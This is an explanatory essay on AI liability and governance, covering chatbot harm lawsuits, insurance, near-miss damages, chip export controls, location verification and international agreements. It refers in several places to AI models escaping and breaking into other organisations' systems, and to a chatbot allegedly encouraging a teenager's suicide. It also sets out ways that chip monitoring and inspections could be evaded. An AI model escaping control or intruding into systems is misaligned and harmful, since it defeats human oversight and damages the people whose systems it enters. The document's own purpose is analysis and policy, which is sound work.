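In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a federal judge in Florida let her defective design claim proceed in 2025 and rejected the defence that software can never be a product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

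The defence that a chatbot only provided factual information is stronger. A library isn't liable if a criminal consults its chemistry books, and a chatbot that gives the same facts to everyone looks fairly similar. The comparison weakens if the chatbot adapts its advice to a user who has described a plan.

Whether a company could have known of a plan depends on its monitoring. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families suing over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities. If such claims succeed, a company that monitors its users closely could face more liability than one that doesn't monitor them. Courts can avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a reasonably careful company would have noticed.

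The rulings against OpenAI so far are procedural or temporary, and none settles whether it is liable for a death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the Adams killing while a related state case continued. Courthouse News reports that the judge accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law on that point.

### Causation and delay

A claimant usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the company's fault or a defect in its product. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Even if the advice was wrong, he has to show that he would have gone to a doctor in time without it.

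Suicide cases are harder still, because people in distress may use a chatbot for the same reasons that put them at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but it doesn't tell us how many of these people got worse because of ChatGPT.

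Suppose 100 users in a vulnerable group would have died anyway, and a defect in a chatbot raises the number to 140. The defect caused 40 of the 140 deaths, or 29%. If the families have only these statistics, none can show that the defect more likely than not caused their relative's death, and the company pays for none of the 40. If the defect instead raised the number to 210, it would have caused 110 of the deaths, or 52%, and the company might have to pay for all 210.

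Chat logs can provide better evidence than statistics, because they record what the chatbot told a particular person. But companies can also use them in their defense. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had misused the product. His parents say it also encouraged him to kill himself. A jury may have to decide which parts of a long conversation mattered.

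Causation is easier to establish when an agent has escaped, because server logs can often show where an attack came from. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence, for example by arguing that nobody told the model to attack.

Payment also comes late. The California litigation could last for years, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since the events in many of the complaints. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $1 billion judgment due in eight years as a cost of about $470 million today. Managers who expect to leave before then may discount it much more.

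Courts can move faster when they order someone to stop. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 to keep her former boyfriend, whom she accused of stalking her, off ChatGPT. A San Francisco judge ordered that the man's account stay blocked, less than one business day after the request, according to her lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* adds that OpenAI had to hand over his chat logs within days. But the order blocked only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, and stopping the development of a model would require far more evidence.

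### Insurers as private inspectors

Insurance can make a company pay some of the cost of a future accident now. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident in eight years charges a premium today, and can charge less if the company takes precautions. The insurer can also inspect the company, require changes, or refuse to cover certain risks. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured when explosions were common.

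An insurer covering the $400 million loss for the developer with the internet-connected test computers would expect to pay out $8 million a year and might charge $10 million. If isolating the computers halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium to $5 million, and the developer would recover the $3 million cost of isolation within the year.

Boiler insurers could learn from many similar explosions, but AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and the models change quickly. Boilers also mostly fail separately, while one faulty model can cause losses for thousands of insured businesses at once.

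Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. These exclusions signal that AI is risky, but they also leave insurers with no reason to inspect it.

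Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's insurance market that pay for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and tests of a customer's AI agents. This combination is close to private inspection, but it mainly concerns businesses that use or sell AI products, not the training of frontier models.

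Frontier developers have trouble getting enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the lower figure reported for Meta.

Insurers may also be poor inspectors in general. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, because they can protect themselves more cheaply by limiting cover or raising prices.

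### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Legislators could require frontier developers to buy insurance, as drivers must in most countries. This would guarantee some money for victims and give every developer at least one outside inspector. Insurers would also in effect license developers, since no developer could operate without cover.

But compulsory insurance only partly solves the problem of the judgment-proof developer. If the developer with $1 billion in assets had to carry $10 billion of cover, the developer and insurer together would face an expected loss of $11 million a year from the $100 billion catastrophe, so the $20 million safeguard would still cost more than it saved them. They would have a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if the cover reached about $19 billion, and insurers are unlikely to offer that much to one AI company.

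Nuclear power shows one way to raise larger sums. American law requires operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which could provide roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law also caps the industry's total liability, so the public may still bear the cost of the worst accidents.

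Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a different remedy in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, because an actual catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill the people it would owe.

Suppose the developer's carelessness causes 1,000 small accidents for every $100 billion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $1 billion of that loss, leaving $99 billion unpaid. Dividing the $99 billion among the small accidents adds $99 million to the damages for each. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the developer should expect about one small accident a year, so the $20 million safeguard now saves it money.

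The Hugging Face break-in might qualify for such damages, but a judge would have to estimate how likely something much worse had been, and nobody has good data on that. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and it doesn't let juries use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. If an accident did $2 million of damage, an extra $99 million would be about 50 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need new law, such as a statutory charge for near misses.

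Large awards for small accidents would also give developers a strong reason to hide the accidents. A company that finds an escaped model before anyone else notices could save $99 million by not reporting it. Near-miss damages would work only alongside incident reporting, with a penalty for concealment larger than the damages a developer hopes to avoid.

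## Control of chips and agreements between states

Compute governance controls AI through the hardware that developers need. The idea is that a company would struggle to conceal 30,000 chips and the 30 megawatts of electricity they use, even if it might be able to conceal a small accident. A government can use compute governance to control a developer that has not signed any agreement, and states could use it to check whether other states are complying with theirs.

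### Why chips are easier to control than models

If each H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer needs 30,000 of them for a little over three months to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. Chips can't be copied in hours the way a model's weights can, so an authority that knows how many chips a factory has made can ask where they all went.

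Very few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. So the United States and a few partners can delay any developer that depends on these suppliers.

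### From export licences to location checks

The US Commerce Department requires a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the department was still approving some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the next generation, Blackwell, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

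A company that can't buy chips may still rent them online from a data centre abroad. Customer checks would require cloud providers to identify who is renting, much as banks must identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify foreign customers and report those training large models. It had not issued a final rule a year later, when President Trump rescinded the Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, only two of which include customer checks.

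The same Biden order had required American developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but that duty ended with the order. The EU still requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't.

Location checks are the newest of these controls. A June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported chips carry a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. An earlier draft gives three examples: on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

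In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine. A chip that stops answering may be in Shenzhen or just switched off, so the rule has to specify what the exporter must do next.

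The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. Exporters might benefit, since the *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Rep. Huizenga's office published it, presents location checks as a way to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

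Both bills are close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included both and a third export-control bill, and that Congress was likely to pass it within days. A year earlier, Nvidia got a similar measure removed with White House support. Even if the defence bill passes, the Commerce Department may not require location checks until late 2027.

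### Smuggling, cheaper training and published weights

Smugglers have found ways around the licences. On 8 December the Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese electronics executive for diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, as PBS News reported in *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors allege that front companies hid the real customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to pass American inspections after shipping the real ones to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested these claims.

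If the allegation about the replicas is true, it supports the strictest version of the Chip Security Act. A replica can fool an inspector who counts servers, and it could fool an audit in the same way, but it has no secret key and can't answer a ping.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025, involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and reports that the agency responsible for enforcement has little money by comparison. At $30,000 a chip, $300 million buys 10,000 chips, which is enough for a substantial data centre but far fewer than the largest developers own.

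In the long run, a bigger problem is that training needs less and less computing power. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, which matched leading American models on many tests, had used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Nvidia had designed those chips to comply with the American export rules of the time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for some dangerous ability to a sixth each year, a developer that needs 100,000 chips for it today would need about 17,000 next year and 2,800 the year after. A government can lower its thresholds to keep up, but it then has to monitor many more chip owners, most of them harmless.

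DeepSeek also published V3's weights, and chip controls do little about a model that anyone can download. Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would therefore ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations and monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s. A group that size would take about six months to reach the training limit, but it would fit in two servers, which could stand in almost any office building. Chip controls are more useful for limiting how widely somebody uses a downloaded model, because running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of hardware.

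### The call for red lines

Chip controls also apply only in the countries that adopt them, which is one reason campaigners want an agreement between states. On 22 September 2025 the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the call.

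The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It didn't choose the limits. The campaign's examples, which CoinGeek lists, include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on AI mass surveillance, and on the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Leaving the choice open probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it gave governments the hardest part of the negotiation.

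By early December 2026 they had reached no such agreement. The closest result is a September 2026 statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of Finland. It calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed it. But the statement is not binding, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

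The American position makes a binding agreement unlikely soon. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). When the red lines campaign began, Semafor doubted that either the United States or China would slow down to enact such limits, and so far neither has.

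In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A framework that took the full year would arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The General Assembly has also created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither can impose rules on states.

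### The Council of Europe convention

States have negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention for signature in September 2024. Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provide legal remedies, and manage risks.

The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come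 from members. If all four were completed on 15 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Even then, the treaty would change little for frontier developers. It doesn't limit training or require states to apply it to national security. Each party can apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so a developer in Europe gets hardly any new duties.

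### What "controllable" means in China

Chinese officials have talked about controlling AI for years. In June 2019, two months after the European expert group issued its guidelines, a Chinese government committee published eight AI principles, including that AI should be secure and "controllable". China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control.

The binding rules are narrower. Since August 2023, interim measures have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the system works much like a licence. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

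An official standard sets out the tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard covers risks ranging from undermining state power and "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made content.

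These rules are more specific than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and a public authority can keep a failing product off the market. But they don't cover models that a company only uses internally, and they don't limit training. They mostly control what a chatbot tells the public, and do much less to ensure that an operator can stop a failing system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that the Chinese government has backed away from stricter safety proposals for fear of falling behind, and that American legislators seem to be doing the same.

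### How inspectors could check an agreement

The highest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10²⁷ operations per model. If the United States and China agreed to that limit, inspectors would need to check that both complied. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: checking what known chips are used for, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips.

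Inspectors checking known chips need access to the data centres and a record of what ran there. A developer can save copies of its model at intervals during training. The inspectors then pick some intervals at random and repeat those parts of the training on computers both sides trust. If the developer has falsified 50 of 1,000 intervals, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

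This confirms only the work that the developer declared, so inspectors must also look for work it left out. If a data centre with 100,000 chips reports work for 70,000 but uses enough electricity for 95,000, its owner needs to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of such evidence: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin fairly soon, though their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Until researchers have done much more work on the technical methods, a determined state could probably get around them. If none of these methods work, inspectors can insist that a site's power stays off.

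New chips are easier to track while so few factories make them. Hidden chips are the hardest to track, and smaller sites are much harder to find than large ones.

| Site, in H100s or equivalent | Power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
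| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts. This figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

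Whether a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training operations. A site with 30,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, so the agreement could survive for a while. If the two countries had to lower the limit to 10²⁵ because training methods improved, the same site could exceed it in ten days.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

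Nuclear inspectors also track a scarce material that few plants can produce, check it against what states have declared, and treat a refusal to cooperate as a warning sign. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a shared danger can lead even rivals to make agreements.

AI chips are harder to police than enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect with a swab and which has few civilian uses when highly enriched. The chips do ordinary business work all over the world, and from outside a building a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. To tell them apart, inspectors may have to examine a company's most valuable secrets. The computing power needed to train a dangerous model also falls every year as programmers find better methods, while the International Atomic Energy Agency's yardstick for a possible bomb stays at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in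 highly enriched form. A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be downloaded.

Nuclear inspection has had failures that an AI agreement could repeat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can report a violation, but other states have to decide how to respond, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question open.

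### Rivals who cheat and states with too much power

Opponents of binding limits argue that a country that obeys them will fall behind one that doesn't. Baker and colleagues agree that one-sided restraint could put a country at a strategic disadvantage. They add that it would do little to prevent some disasters, because a careless rival could still cause them.

The obvious reply is to bind both sides at once. In the statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argue that no company or country can slow down alone, though Fortune (2026) notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down now. A treaty could be written to take effect only once every state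 with more than a certain number of chips has joined. That would address the worry about acting alone, but it will still be reasonable to worry about cheating until inspectors have better tools. The objection is also much weaker against modest rules. For example, isolating its test computers costs a developer some money but is unlikely to let competitors overtake it.

Another answer is to stay ahead instead of negotiating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that agreements might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. But a lead doesn't make the leader's models safe, and the developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 were American. Export controls can also make a later agreement harder to check, because a country that can't buy chips has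 a reason to build its own factories, which inspectors would also have to watch.

The other main objection is that control of chips gives states too much power. Officials who could see every large training run and switch off the chips might favour friendly companies or silence critics. China's filing rules show how a safety check can also be used for censorship. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months, checking models without revealing their contents, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

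A related concern among poorer countries is that a treaty could lock in the advantage of countries that already own the chips. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips.

Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that a few companies already hold much of this power, and that voters can't remove the people who run them. This is a good argument for control by democratic governments, but not by dictatorships. An off switch that needs the consent of several rival states would be harder to abuse than one controlled by a single government, but slower to use in an emergency.
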